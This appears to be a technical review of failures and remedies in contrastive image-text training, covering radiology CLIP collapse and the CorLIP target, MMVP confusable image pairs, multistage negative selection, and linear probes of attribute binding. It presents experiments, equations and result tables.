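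With batches of 128, the AUC peaked and then fell, while the training loss kept falling. The AUC dropped from 66.1% to 60.1% with full reports, from 68.1% to 61.1% with impressions and from 68.2% to 66.5% with single sentences. With batches of 1,024, the models did no better than guessing. Their AUC stayed near 50% and their loss near ln 1,024, or 6.93. Gao and colleagues picked the peaks on the test set, which makes the falls look slightly larger, and they did not repeat the runs with different random seeds. But both failures occurred with all three kinds of text, and again with SigLIP's loss, which is computed separately for each image-text pair.

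*Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* reports that fine-tuning CLIP on MIMIC-CXR for more than 10 epochs made it worse, and gives overfitting as the likely reason. To test this usual explanation for a late fall in accuracy, Gao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the 14 labels directly, using the same images, image encoder and training schedule. The classifier's accuracy did not fall late in training, and CLIP's best accuracy was well below the classifier's.

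This control shows that the images and the image encoder did not cause the decline. It does not rule out overfitting specific to matching, because predicting 14 labels is a different task from telling 60,000 reports apart. Doubling the data helps check for this, since more data normally reduces overfitting. With 120,000 pairs, the AUC still fell by 5.3 points for reports (6.0 with 60,000), 7.5 for impressions (7.0) and 3.2 for sentences (1.7).

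### Cubes and spheres in place of hearts and lungs

Radiology data differs from web data in many ways, including vocabulary and the look of the images, but Gao and colleagues suspected that only the structure of the reports mattered. Every chest has the same anatomy, each part is in one of a few states, and each report combines statements about several parts. The researchers built an artificial dataset, CLEVR-Radiology, with this structure and nothing else from medicine.

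Each of its 60,000 images shows two cubes, a sphere and a cylinder in nearly fixed positions. Each object has a colour, a size and a material, making 12 attributes in total. The normal values are grey, medium and rubber. Six attributes are abnormal in 20% of images and the other six in 3%. A program writes the reports from templates, always mentioning abnormal attributes and only sometimes mentioning normal ones. About 95% of the reports have unique wording, but they describe only 3,027 different scenes. Random coloured patches, unrelated to the reports, add visual clutter.

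Both failures recurred. With batches of 256, accuracy rose and then fell while the loss kept falling, and with batches of 4,096, the model learned nothing. Both failures can therefore occur without medical language or X-ray images.

### The semantic floor

Take one image and a batch of B reports, m of which are true of the image, including its own. Suppose the model knows every clinical fact and gives all true reports the same score. The probability of the paired report can then be at most 1/m, which it reaches when the false reports get no probability at all. CLIP's loss for this image is minus the logarithm of that probability, so

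$$L\geq -\ln\frac{1}{m}=\ln m$$

Gao and colleagues call ln m the semantic floor. If a quarter of the reports in a batch of 128 are true of the image, m is 32 and the floor is 3.47. Guessing gives a loss of 4.85, so a model can use clinical knowledge to reduce the loss by only 1.39. With the same fraction in a batch of 1,024, guessing gives a loss of 6.93 and the floor is 5.55, so the difference is still 1.39.

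To see what the loss rewards at the floor, let $s_j$ be the score of report j, meaning its similarity to the image divided by the temperature, and $p_j$ its probability. The derivative of the loss with respect to the paired report's score $s_1$ is $p_1-1$. At the floor $p_1$ is 1/m, so raising only this score lowers the loss at the rate

$$1-\frac{1}{m}$$

With m = 32, the rate is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. In this account, no clinical fact separates the paired report from the other 31, but the model can tell them apart using a lead marker on the film, a pacemaker or a radiologist's wording. If only the paired report is true, m is 1 and the reward is zero.

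The floor assumes that all true reports get equal scores, but a model could go somewhat below it using clinical facts alone. Suppose that an enlarged heart and a pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) each occur independently in 20% of images, and that each text states whether one of them, chosen at random, is present. For an image with an enlarged heart and no effusion, half the texts in the batch are true: one tenth of all texts report an enlarged heart and four tenths report no effusion. Giving each enlarged-heart text four times the weight of each no-effusion text lowers the expected loss by 0.22, from ln(0.5B) to ln(0.4B), because the rarer statement is better evidence of a match even though both are true. A loss below ln m therefore does not by itself prove that the model uses a shortcut.

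### Splitting the gradient

The same reasoning can separate the useful part of each update from the harmful part. Let e be the vector with a 1 for the paired report and 0 for all others, and q the vector with 1/m for every true report and 0 for the false ones. Gradient descent moves the scores in the direction e − p, which one can write as

$$e-p=(q-p)+(e-q)$$

The first bracket, the semantic part, raises the scores of reports that are true of the image and lowers the scores of false ones. It becomes zero once p equals q. The second bracket, the identity part, raises the score of the paired report and lowers the scores of all other true reports. It does not contain p, so it stays the same as the model learns.

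At the start of training, every report has probability 1/B. The two parts are then at right angles, and their squared lengths are

$$\|q-p\|^2=m\Big(\frac{1}{m}-\frac{1}{B}\Big)^2+\frac{B-m}{B^2}=\frac{B-m}{mB}$$

$$\|e-q\|^2=\Big(1-\frac{1}{m}\Big)^2+\frac{m-1}{m^2}=\frac{m-1}{m}$$

Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{\|e-q\|^2}{\|q-p\|^2}=\frac{B(m-1)}{B-m}$$

If a quarter of the reports are true, the ratio is 41 at B = 128 and 340 at B = 1,024. The semantic part is 1/(1 + ratio) of the total squared length, or about 2.4% at the smaller batch size and 0.3% at the larger.

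Gao and colleagues conclude that in large batches the identity part overwhelms the semantic part before the model has learned anything. But the ratio describes the scores for a single image, and the gradient for the encoders' weights sums over all images in the batch. Semantic parts from different images add up in this sum because they push the weights towards the same features, while identity parts may largely cancel because each pushes towards features peculiar to its own pair. In the linear model, the first gradient is close to the cross-covariance matrix, whose expected size hardly depends on the batch size. The ratio shows how badly CLIP's target fits the data, but a full explanation of the collapse probably must also include the optimiser and the learning rate.

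### Evidence for the mechanism

Gao and colleagues could calculate the floor for CLEVR-Radiology before training, from the probabilities used to generate its scenes and sentences. For both full reports and single sentences, accuracy peaked when the training loss was near this floor and declined as the loss fell further. This is the strongest support for the theory, because they did not adjust the prediction to fit the training curves.

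The result can still be called overfitting. In CLEVR-Radiology, the coloured patches have no connection with the text, so an encoder can use them only by memorising which patches came with which report. The floor explains why training rewards memorisation much more strongly in a matching model than in a classifier trained on the same images. In real X-rays, some cues might also work on new pairs, for example if one hospital department used its own markers and phrases. Measuring the loss on held-out pairs would help to distinguish these cues from memorised ones.

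For MIMIC-CXR, nobody knows the true floor, so Gao and colleagues checked which parts of the X-ray best matched a given phrase. They compared the phrase's embedding with the image encoder's output for each part of the image, and counted a success if the best-matching point lay inside a box that radiologists had approved. For cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, the success rate fell from 0.394 at the peak to 0.213 at the end of training, and the best-matching areas moved from the heart to markers and medical devices. The theory predicts this kind of drift, but the result doesn't prove that the markers helped the model identify pairs. Covering the markers and measuring the change in the match scores would test this more directly.

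False negatives are common in real batches. A sentence reporting lung opacity fitted 11% of the other images, and even one reporting a fracture fitted 1.7%. In a batch of 1,024, that is 111 and 17 images.

Ko and Park (2025), in *Bringing CLIP to the Clinic*, had already blamed repeated reports for the trouble with large batches. "No acute cardiopulmonary process" is the entire impression of 37,962 reports in MIMIC. When they added 130,000 normal X-rays with the same one-line report, zero-shot AUC for pneumonia fell from 81.2% to 77.2%. But discarding normal cases would also be harmful. When models had to match a normal X-ray to the one normal report among 3,000, those trained without the extra cases succeeded at most 3.1% of the time, while those trained with them succeeded more than 80% of the time.

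### CorLIP: counting every true text as a match

Gao and colleagues' remedy, CorLIP, replaces e with an estimate of q and changes nothing else. Before training, a parser turns every report into a list of findings, each marked present or absent. A sentence then counts as a match for an image if the image's own report agrees with everything the sentence states.

Suppose an X-ray shows an enlarged heart and no effusion, and the batch contains the sentences "The heart is enlarged", "Cardiomegaly", "No pleural effusion" and "Large left effusion". If the first is the paired sentence, CLIP's target is 1, 0, 0, 0, while CorLIP's is 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0. Longer texts may be partly true, so CorLIP scores them by the share of their statements that are correct. A report with four correct findings out of five gets 0.8 before CorLIP scales the scores to add up to one.

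The table compares training targets at a batch size of 128. CheXbert is a parser that covers 13 broad findings, and MedGemma is a language model that Gao and colleagues used to extract 30 finer ones. VinDr is a separate set of X-rays with 28 labels. The last column shows the success rate at locating findings. All figures are percentages.

| Target | Text | MIMIC AUC, peak | MIMIC AUC, final | VinDr AUC | Locating findings |
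|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Report | 66.1 | 60.1 | 83.0 | 22.4 |
| CLIP | Impression | 68.1 | 61.1 | 79.6 | 30.8 |
| CLIP | Sentence | 68.2 | 66.5 | 83.1 | 30.7 |
| Ko and Park | Report | 78.9 | 77.9 | 84.1 | 35.8 |
| CorLIP, CheXbert | Report | 77.3 | 75.4 | 83.7 | 34.5 |
| CorLIP, CheXbert | Impression | 79.0 | 72.5 | 82.7 | 33.1 |
| CorLIP, CheXbert | Sentence | 81.6 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 37.7 |
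| CorLIP, MedGemma | Report | 74.1 | 73.9 | 87.3 | 36.9 |
| CorLIP, MedGemma | Impression | 70.8 | 63.4 | 85.2 | 34.1 |
| CorLIP, MedGemma | Sentence | 75.8 | 75.8 | 87.3 | 41.6 |

With single sentences, CorLIP almost eliminated the fall in AUC and did better than the supervised classifier. With impressions, the AUC still fell by 6.5 to 7.4 points, about as much as with CLIP. Gao and colleagues attribute this to impressions being incomplete summaries, which makes a single score of partial agreement a poor target. If they are right, the remedy works only when the text is simple enough for the parser to determine whether it is true.

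CorLIP also made large batches usable, but again only when training on sentences. With the MedGemma parser, its peak AUC rose from 71.1% at a batch size of 16 to 77.0% at 512, and was still 75.7% at 2,048. At a batch size of 1,024, training on reports or impressions failed even with corrected targets. With CheXbert, increasing the data from 60,000 to 120,000 sentence pairs raised CorLIP's peak AUC from 81.6% to 86.5%, while CLIP's best AUC rose only from 68.2% to 70.6%.

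In a test on 25,528 three-dimensional CT scans, CLIP's AUC peaked at 67.9% with full reports and then fell by about five points. Switching to single sentences raised the peak to 75.8%, and adding CorLIP raised it to 79.3%, so most of the gain came from the shorter text. Each batch held only 18 scans, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether CorLIP helps CT models use large batches.

### What the parser adds and removes

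Some of CorLIP's improvement may come from the parser's medical knowledge rather than from removing a harmful incentive. CheXbert's findings are nearly the same as the labels in the MIMIC test, which gives the model something close to supervised training on the test categories. The MedGemma results are better evidence, because its findings match the test labels less closely and using it improved performance on VinDr by about four points. A control that kept CLIP's original target and supplied the same findings through a separate classification loss would show how much the target matters.

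CorLIP does not correct the neglect of findings that the parser leaves out, and it can make the encoder neglect distinctions that the parser ignores. CheXbert does not record which lung is affected, so CorLIP treats "left pleural effusion" as a match for an X-ray with an effusion on the right. Training then rewards the encoder less for representing the side. But if the findings are very detailed, few reports agree on all of them, and the target becomes almost the same as CLIP's.

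Xue and colleagues observed a severe form of this problem in a model that learned from images alone. They trained it on CIFAR-100 to treat images as matches if they belonged to the same one of 20 broad classes. Probe accuracy for the 100 finer categories rose for about 200 epochs and then fell. Adding the ordinary contrastive loss, which separates individual images, raised the final accuracy from 26.1% to 41.4%. Training a model partly to tell similar examples apart can therefore be useful, and removing that objective entirely may not be the best choice for X-rays either.

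Parsing takes little compute, and MedGemma processed 120,000 reports in about an hour and a half on one GPU. Other methods don't use a fixed list of findings. *Sample-Specific Debiasing for Better Image-Text Models* (2023) uses the probability a language model gives to a report's text to estimate how common its content is, and corrects the loss accordingly. *SCCL-DT* (2026) leaves suspected false negatives out of the loss instead of counting them as matches, so a wrong guess doesn't train the model on a false match.

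### Why web captions should be less affected

Gao and colleagues expect the mechanism to be weak in general CLIP training because a web caption usually describes something specific to its image. Web captions also rarely describe what is absent, whereas many radiology sentences do, which makes them interchangeable.

False negatives also occur in web data. Bulat, Ouali and Tzimiropoulos (2024), in *FFF*, examined batches of 1,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions and often found captions that suited an image better than its own. Counting likely false negatives as matches raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 18.6% to 21.3%. However, the baseline still learned in batches of about 8,000, so the problem was much milder than in radiology.

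How rare chance matches must be depends on the batch size. Suppose one caption in a thousand fits a given image by chance. In CLIP's batches of 32,768, about 33 unpaired captions would fit each image, and the gradient formula gives a semantic share of 3%, about the same as for X-rays in batches of 128. But learning what the images show could lower CLIP's loss from 10.4 to 3.5, a reduction of 6.9, compared with 1.39 for the X-rays. CLIP would therefore have far more to learn before shortcuts became the only way to lower the loss further. The possible reduction, ln(B/m), may be a better guide than the gradient ratio to whether training will succeed.

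### Learned first and lost later

In the experiments with planted bits and digits, the easy feature was enough to solve the matching task, and the encoder never learned the harder ones. The X-ray models learned the clinical features first, but those features were not enough to solve the task, so further training favoured whatever identified the pair. The closest earlier case is fine-tuning CLIP on captions with number codes, which also made a model lose abilities it already had.

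The choice of remedy depends on whether the model learned a feature and then lost it, or never learned it at all. Stopping early can preserve the feature only in the first case. Some remedies for saturation would also make false negatives worse. A loss that requires a wider margin between the paired report and all others applies that margin even to reports that are equally true. Hard negatives carry a similar risk. Kim, Shim and Lee (2025) found in *FALCON* that the share of false negatives rose substantially when they filled batches with the most similar pairs.

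Ko and Park trained CLIP with altered reports that denied a finding visible in the chest X-ray. The model's accuracy in rejecting such denials rose from 75.4% to 97.3%, but its accuracy in choosing a complete report over one with a finding left out fell slightly, from 72.4% to 71.7%. A denial such as "No pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung) is false for the X-ray it was written for but true of many others in the batch. When Ko and Park combined the altered reports with targets that gave partial credit to similar reports, and added another encoder for the relations between findings, accuracy in choosing the complete report rose to 80.1%.

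It is still unclear what the X-ray models lose. Gao and colleagues suggest that the encoders give up capacity for clinical facts to store details of individual pairs. But their tests all compare images with text, so the image encoder may still represent an enlarged heart even if the match no longer depends on it. Linear probes at peak performance and at the end of training could distinguish these two explanations.

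## Image pairs CLIP cannot tell apart, and training in stages

The X-ray studies began with a list of clinical findings and tested whether a model recognised them. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) instead searched for photographs that CLIP confuses and then examined how they differ. Their benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has become a common test for methods meant to recover neglected features. One such method trains CLIP in stages, each time with negatives that the previous model placed close together.

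### Searching for confusable pairs

Tong and colleagues embedded images from ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a web collection, with OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14 and with DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They looked for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. From these they built a set of 150 pairs and wrote a question about a visible difference in each, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. Asking each question about both images in a pair gives 300 questions. Four volunteers answered 95.7% of them correctly.

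GPT-4 sorted the questions into nine patterns:

- orientation and direction, such as which way a school bus points
- presence of specific features
- state and condition, such as whether the ground is wet
- quantity and count
- positional and relational context, or where things are relative to each other
- colour and appearance
- structural and physical characteristics
- texts, including symbols
- viewpoint and perspective, or where the photographer stood

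The 300 questions are for chat models. Tong and colleagues made a second version for CLIP itself, MMVP-VLM, which replaces the questions with short captions such as "a rabbit facing left". It has 15 pairs for each pattern, 135 in total.

The search kept only pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically, so a low score for the original CLIP was nearly guaranteed and can't show how common such failures are. Measuring how common they are would take a random sample of image pairs that differ in orientation, count and so on. The search also missed any difference that DINOv2 doesn't capture. As Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *un²CLIP*, the selection was adversarial to the original CLIP. Other models therefore have an advantage on the test. Retraining CLIP would tend to raise its score even if it only changed which images the model confuses.

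### Chance level and small numbers

A model gets credit for a pair only if it is right about both images. Guessing each answer independently succeeds 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time. But a chat model that sees no difference between the images will usually give the same answer twice, which is right for only one image and gets no credit. Its expected score is therefore near zero, so a score below 25% doesn't necessarily mean that a model does worse than one that can't tell the images apart.

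The same holds for CLIP. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the image embeddings and $y_1$ and $y_2$ the caption embeddings, the model matches both images correctly when

$$x_1\cdot(y_1-y_2)>0\quad\text{and}\quad x_2\cdot(y_1-y_2)<0$$

If $y_1-y_2$ points in a random direction, the two products have opposite signs with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between the image embeddings. At a cosine of 0.95, θ is about 18 degrees, so the signs differ 10% of the time and both are correct 5% of the time. This is only a rough guide because CLIP's embeddings do not spread evenly in all directions, but the appropriate baseline is probably between 5% and 25%.

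With 15 pairs per pattern, one pair moves a pattern's score by 6.7 points. Independent guessing would score at least 26.7% on a pattern, or four pairs right, more than half the time. The average over all 135 pairs varies less, but its standard error is still about 3.4 points when the score is near 20%. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller CLIP model three times with different random seeds, and the three runs got 16, 20 and 24 pairs right. They warn against interpreting scores on single patterns.

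Different groups report different scores even for the unmodified OpenAI ViT-L/14. Tong and colleagues report an average of 19.3%, *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) reports 18.5%, and Wang and colleagues report 17.8%. For orientation alone, Tong and colleagues report 13.3% and the other two report 6.7%.

### Larger encoders and newer methods

Tong and colleagues also tested CLIP-style models with more parameters and different training data. The table shows some of their results in per cent.

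| Encoder | Average | Orientation | State | Colour | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 19.3 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 53.3 | 6.7 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 | 25.2 | 6.7 | 60.0 | 53.3 | 13.3 |
| EVA02 ViT-bigE/14+ | 33.3 | 13.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 20.0 |
| SigLIP ViT-SO/14 | 37.8 | 26.7 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 20.0 |
| DFN ViT-H/14 | 39.3 | 20.0 | 73.3 | 66.7 | 13.3 |

EVA02 has about twelve times as many parameters as OpenAI's model, but its orientation score is the same. Tong and colleagues concluded that scale helps only with colour and state. Higher image resolution brought little or no improvement.

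More recent work has tried to repair existing encoders, but the encoders described here still fail on more than half of the pairs. Han and colleagues' diffusion method, which reached 33.3%, appears to have been tested on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues list published scores for other methods that use feedback from an image generator to improve OpenAI's ViT-L/14, including 25.9% for DIVA and 32.6% for *un²CLIP*. *un²CLIP* also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 75.5% to 62.4%. Wang and colleagues' own method raised SigLIP from 39.3% to 41.5% in a single run, a gain of three pairs.

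### Chat models that see through CLIP

Many multimodal chat models pass an image through a CLIP encoder and feed the result to a language model. In late 2023, Tong and colleagues tested models of this kind on MMVP, and most scored below 25%. LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP ViT-L/14, scored 24.7%, and GPT-4V scored 38.7%. Swapping the order of the answer options raised GPT-4V's score only slightly, to 40.3%.

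LLaVA-1.5's scores on the nine patterns correlated with CLIP's at 0.87, which Tong and colleagues took as a sign that the chat model inherits CLIP's weaknesses. But the scores of Google's Bard and Gemini, which were not known to use CLIP, also correlated with CLIP's, at 0.79 and 0.72, so some patterns may be harder for any model.

Changing the encoder gives better evidence. When Tong and colleagues alternated CLIP's outputs for each part of the image with DINOv2's, the original LLaVA rose from 5.5% to 16.7% and followed instructions about as well as before. LLaVA-1.5 rose from 24.7% to 28.0%. They had used DINOv2 to help select the pairs, which favours it, but MAE, an image-only encoder not used in the selection, gave almost the same result (27.3%). But the encoder was not the only limit on performance. With the same CLIP encoder at the same resolution, the original LLaVA scored 6.0% and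 LLaVA-1.5 24.7%, so CLIP's outputs must have contained some information that the better-trained LLaVA-1.5 could use and the original could not.

Chat models have improved greatly since then. On *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), another test of visual perception, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 12.6%, GPT-5.5 scored 55.2% and Gemini-3.5-Flash scored 69.9%. This test uses different images and scoring from MMVP, so the results do not show how many of the MMVP pairs these models would still confuse.

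### Multistage contrastive training

Zhang and colleagues treated CLIP's failures on MMVP as feature suppression and tried to cure them by choosing the negatives. If all the negatives share the features that a model already uses, those features can't identify the true partner, and the model has to find others. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model with ordinary negatives, or take an existing one, and embed all the training images.
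2. Sort the embeddings into K clusters with k-means, which groups vectors around K centres.
3. Train another encoder, drawing each image's negatives only from its own cluster.
4. Cluster the new encoder's embeddings as well. In the next stage, negatives must share the image's cluster in every earlier stage.
5. After the last stage, join the embeddings from all the encoders end to end.

In the earlier product-photograph example, the first model would group the packs by printed name. In the next stage, all 511 negatives show the same printed name as the true image, so learning the colour of the pack lowers the loss by 1.42 instead of 0.004. The new encoder may stop encoding the name, much as hard negatives made image-only models worse at colour, but the joined embedding still contains it.

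The number of stages has a limit, because each group must hold enough images to fill a batch. With M training images, batches of size b and N rounds of clustering, the method requires

$$K^N\leq \frac{M}{b}$$

For CLIP, Zhang and colleagues used Conceptual 12M, ten clusters and batches of 8,192. The dataset fills about 1,465 batches, which allows three rounds. Each of the three extra stages started from OpenAI's weights and trained only the last six blocks of the image encoder, with the text encoder frozen. For the ViT-L/14, each stage lasted 20 epochs.

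On MMVP-VLM, the average for ViT-L/14 rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, and a ResNet-50 version rose from 19.3% to 24.4%. These are the ViT scores in per cent:

| Pattern | Original | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 26.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Specific features | 13.3 | 33.3 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| State | 26.7 | 66.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| Count | 6.7 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
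| Position | 6.7 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Colour | 40.0 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 66.7 | 80.0 |
| Structure | 26.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 46.7 |
| Texts | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Viewpoint | 20.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Average | 20.0 | 29.6 | 23.7 | 25.9 | 32.6 |

The joined model got 17 more pairs right than the original. State and colour, the two patterns that also improve with scale, account for 13 of them. Orientation fell from four correct pairs to one, but that may not be a real loss, since two other groups found that the original model got only one orientation pair right.

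The way the embeddings are joined may also have hurt orientation. A frozen text encoder gives a caption the same embedding y at every stage. If the joined image embedding is compared with four copies of y, the match score is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{3}x_k\cdot y=4\,\bar{x}\cdot y$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the four image embeddings. A linear probe on the joined embedding could learn to rely on the encoder that represents orientation best, but matching gives all four the same weight, so three poor encoders can outvote a good one.

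Captions may also leave out orientation, as they do most spatial relations. If captions rarely include which way an animal faces, even a batch containing only rabbits would seldom train the image encoder to represent direction.

### Extra training, joined encoders and missing controls

Stage 1 alone gained 13 of the 17 pairs, and the later stages scored lower than stage 1, so most of the improvement came from a single round of further training. That round trained the model for 20 more epochs on new data and restricted the negatives at the same time. Combining the encoders may also have helped by averaging out their individual errors, regardless of which negatives they had trained on.

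A suitable control would be to train three encoders on the same data for the same number of epochs, using random negatives and different random seeds, then join them to the original. If that model also reached about 32.6%, the clustering would have contributed nothing. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a control for CLIP.

Wang and colleagues' experiments partly answer this. They trained the same OpenAI model for one epoch with ordinary negatives and raised its average on MMVP-VLM from 17.8% to 22.2% with Conceptual 12M, and to 24.2% over three runs with the smaller Conceptual Captions. These gains are a third to a half of Zhang and colleagues' 12.6 points, after far less training. But Wang and colleagues also trained the encoder to reproduce DINOv2's similarities between images, which could help it on pairs chosen with DINOv2.

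They found that the effect of this kind of fine-tuning depends on temperature. Training a ViT-B/16 with the contrastive loss alone lowered average zero-shot accuracy on 12 datasets from 61.8% to 57.9% at τ = 0.07, but raised it to 62.9% at τ = 0.01. The low temperature concentrates training on the most similar negatives in a batch, without any clustering. The lower temperature had no clear effect on MMVP-VLM.

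Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2024) included more controls in *CLIP-MoE*, which applies the staged method to about a million images with detailed captions. It combines parts of the four encoders into one network instead of joining their embeddings, and a small router chooses two of these parts for each piece of the input. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model ranked a correct match first.

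| Model | MS-COCO, find caption | MS-COCO, find image | Flickr30k, find caption | Flickr30k, find image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 56.1 | 35.4 | 48.5 | 28.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 63.3 | 44.5 | 50.5 | 38.5 |
| Original and fine-tuned combined | 62.6 | 43.4 | 56.4 | 37.6 |
| *CLIP-MoE* | 65.0 | 46.8 | 60.5 | 42.1 |

On MS-COCO, ordinary fine-tuning on the same captions gave about four fifths of the gain. On Flickr30k, it gave three quarters of the gain in finding images but only a sixth in finding captions. *CLIP-MoE* also beat a combination of the original model and one ordinarily fine-tuned model by 2.4 to 4.5 points. That combination had two components instead of four, so even this difference may not come entirely from the choice of negatives.

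The separate components of *CLIP-MoE* did not improve steadily on MMVP. The original averaged 37.0%, and the three later stages averaged 36.3%, 37.8% and 34.1%. The original's score is far above the 20.0% in the earlier paper, so the scoring has presumably changed. The score on colour fell from 26.7% to 6.7% over the stages, though it rose in the earlier experiment. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so these shifts are weak evidence that each stage specialises in a different feature.

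The evidence for the method is much stronger on CIFAR-MNIST, the photographs with an added handwritten digit. The rise in probe accuracy for the photograph from 0.29 to 0.87 compares the best results before and after, which came at different temperatures. At τ = 0.1 accuracy rose from 0.29 to 0.83, and at 0.25 and 0.5 it rose from 0.10 to 0.87. A rival method that varied the temperature during training ran for 600 epochs, as long as the three stages together, and stayed at 0.09, so longer training alone probably doesn't explain the gain. Joining several encoders would not have helped much either if they had all missed the photograph.

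More clusters speed up the recovery. One round of clustering into K groups can neutralise at most log₂ K bits of the handwriting. With two clusters per round, the photograph stayed suppressed up to stage 4 and then abruptly became readable at stage 5. With five clusters, three stages were enough. Natural photographs differ in far more ways, and a thousand clusters of Conceptual 12M would still hold about 12,000 images each. Dogs in one cluster might differ in breed, setting and colour, so CLIP would not need to learn which way they face.

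### Distinctions that a corpus forces

A training corpus can also be designed to supply the right negatives. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, published in August 2026, tested this on a model that matches sound recordings to text. After the model's developers added a large amount of speech to the training data, its zero-shot accuracy at recognising spoken keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but its accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 34.8% to 21.1%.

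Fine-tuning on 7,442 clips from CREMA-D, in which 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences with different emotions, raised emotion accuracy to 50.8% and lowered keyword accuracy only to 84.5%. Fine-tuning for the same number of passes on 29,428 clips whose captions named an emotion or a sound such as laughter left emotion accuracy at 21.0%. A caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" mentions the voice, but the ducks may be enough to identify the clip. In CREMA-D, the words are often the same, so the model has to use the emotion to tell the clips apart.

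To check whether differences between the recordings were responsible instead, the study kept the larger set's audio but replaced its captions with 16 short descriptions of emotional tone. Emotion accuracy averaged 31.0% over three runs, compared with 22.1% for the original captions. If the 16 descriptions were equally common, recognising the right one would lower the loss by ln 16, or 2.77, and the model could lower it further only by memorising clips.

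The new captions also left out the ducks and everything else about the scene, so the experiment both changed the negatives and removed the competing features. Another experiment kept the original captions and put clips with similar scenes in the same batch. Emotion accuracy was 22.2%, against 23.1% with random batches. The captions in each batch still differed in small details, which may have been enough for the model to match them to the clips. Similar negatives therefore don't guarantee that a model will learn the intended feature.

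The effect was also smaller on more natural speech. CREMA-D and the main emotion test both use actors who repeat fixed sentences, which may have helped the transfer between them. On IEMOCAP, which contains improvised speech, the new captions raised accuracy only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

The study predicts that mixing a small controlled corpus into a large natural one could reduce the benefit of the controlled corpus. An angry clip would then be compared mostly with negatives about ducks and trains, which a model can reject without detecting the anger. The controlled clips would have to share a batch to remain useful, but the study did not test this.

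## Features that are encoded but not used in matching

If CLIP's encoders represent a distinction that matching doesn't use, fixing this should take a much smaller change than the further training needed if they had never learned it. Researchers have examined this most closely for attribute binding, or which property belongs to which object, for example that the cube is red and the ball is blue.

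### Captions as unordered words

In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built about 53,000 tests from annotated photographs. In each test, a model had to choose between a correct caption and one with two words swapped, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose correctly 62% of the time for attributes and 63% for relations, where guessing gives 50%. BLIP, a related model, reached 88% for attributes, so the photographs were clear enough for a model to do much better than CLIP.

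CLIP was somewhat sensitive to word order. Given a caption and four scrambled versions of it, CLIP chose the original 46% of the time on MS-COCO and 59% on Flickr30k, compared with 20% by chance. But ordinary retrieval hardly required word order. When Yuksekgonul and colleagues shuffled the words of every test caption, or cut each photograph into nine pieces and rearranged them, most models lost little accuracy in matching images to captions. The images and captions in most training batches can also be matched without using word order.

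NegCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on MS-COCO to improve its handling of attributes and relations, with word-swapped captions and similar photographs as extra negatives. Accuracy rose from 62% to 71% for attributes and from 63% to 81% for relations. These results do not show whether the original encoders had failed to represent which attributes belonged to which objects and how the objects were related.

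### Probing each encoder separately

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* tested the image and text encoders separately. For each kind of object, the researchers trained one linear probe on image embeddings and another on caption embeddings to predict that object's attribute, such as the colour of the cube. Each computer-generated scene held two objects, which were simple shapes in CLEVR and animals in PUG:SPAR and PUG:SPARE. In PUG:SPAR, an animal's attributes depend on whether it stands on the left or the right, a clue that PUG:SPARE removes. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

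| Dataset | Choosing between correct and swapped caption | Image probe | Caption probe | Choosing after linear correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 58 | 96 | 100 | 95 |
| PUG:SPAR | 53 | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| PUG:SPARE | 50 | 95 | 100 | 94 |

Chance accuracy is 50% for the captions and 12% to 25% for the probes. Both embeddings therefore contain the binding, although the accuracy of matching them is close to chance.

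A small example shows how this can happen. Let the first number in an embedding stand for the contents of the scene, regardless of how they are combined. Suppose the image encoder writes the binding into the second number and the text encoder writes it into the third:

- image embedding: (1, b, 0)
- caption embedding: (1, 0, b)

Here b is 0.3 for a red cube with a blue ball and −0.3 for a blue cube with a red ball. A probe can recover b from either embedding, but the cosine similarity is 1/1.09, or 0.92, for both the right and the wrong caption. Swapping the second and third numbers of the caption embedding raises the similarity to 1 for the right caption and lowers it to 0.83 for the wrong one.

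The linear correction in the table's last column, called LABCLIP, learns such a rearrangement. It multiplies every caption embedding by one matrix A, so the match score becomes $x\cdot Ay$. Training starts from the identity matrix and uses swapped captions as negatives, and both encoders stay frozen. A matrix cannot add information about the caption, so the improvement must come from information already in the embeddings. The probes also support this. The weights of the image and caption probes had a cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.20 before the correction, depending on the dataset, and 0.65 to 0.78 afterwards.

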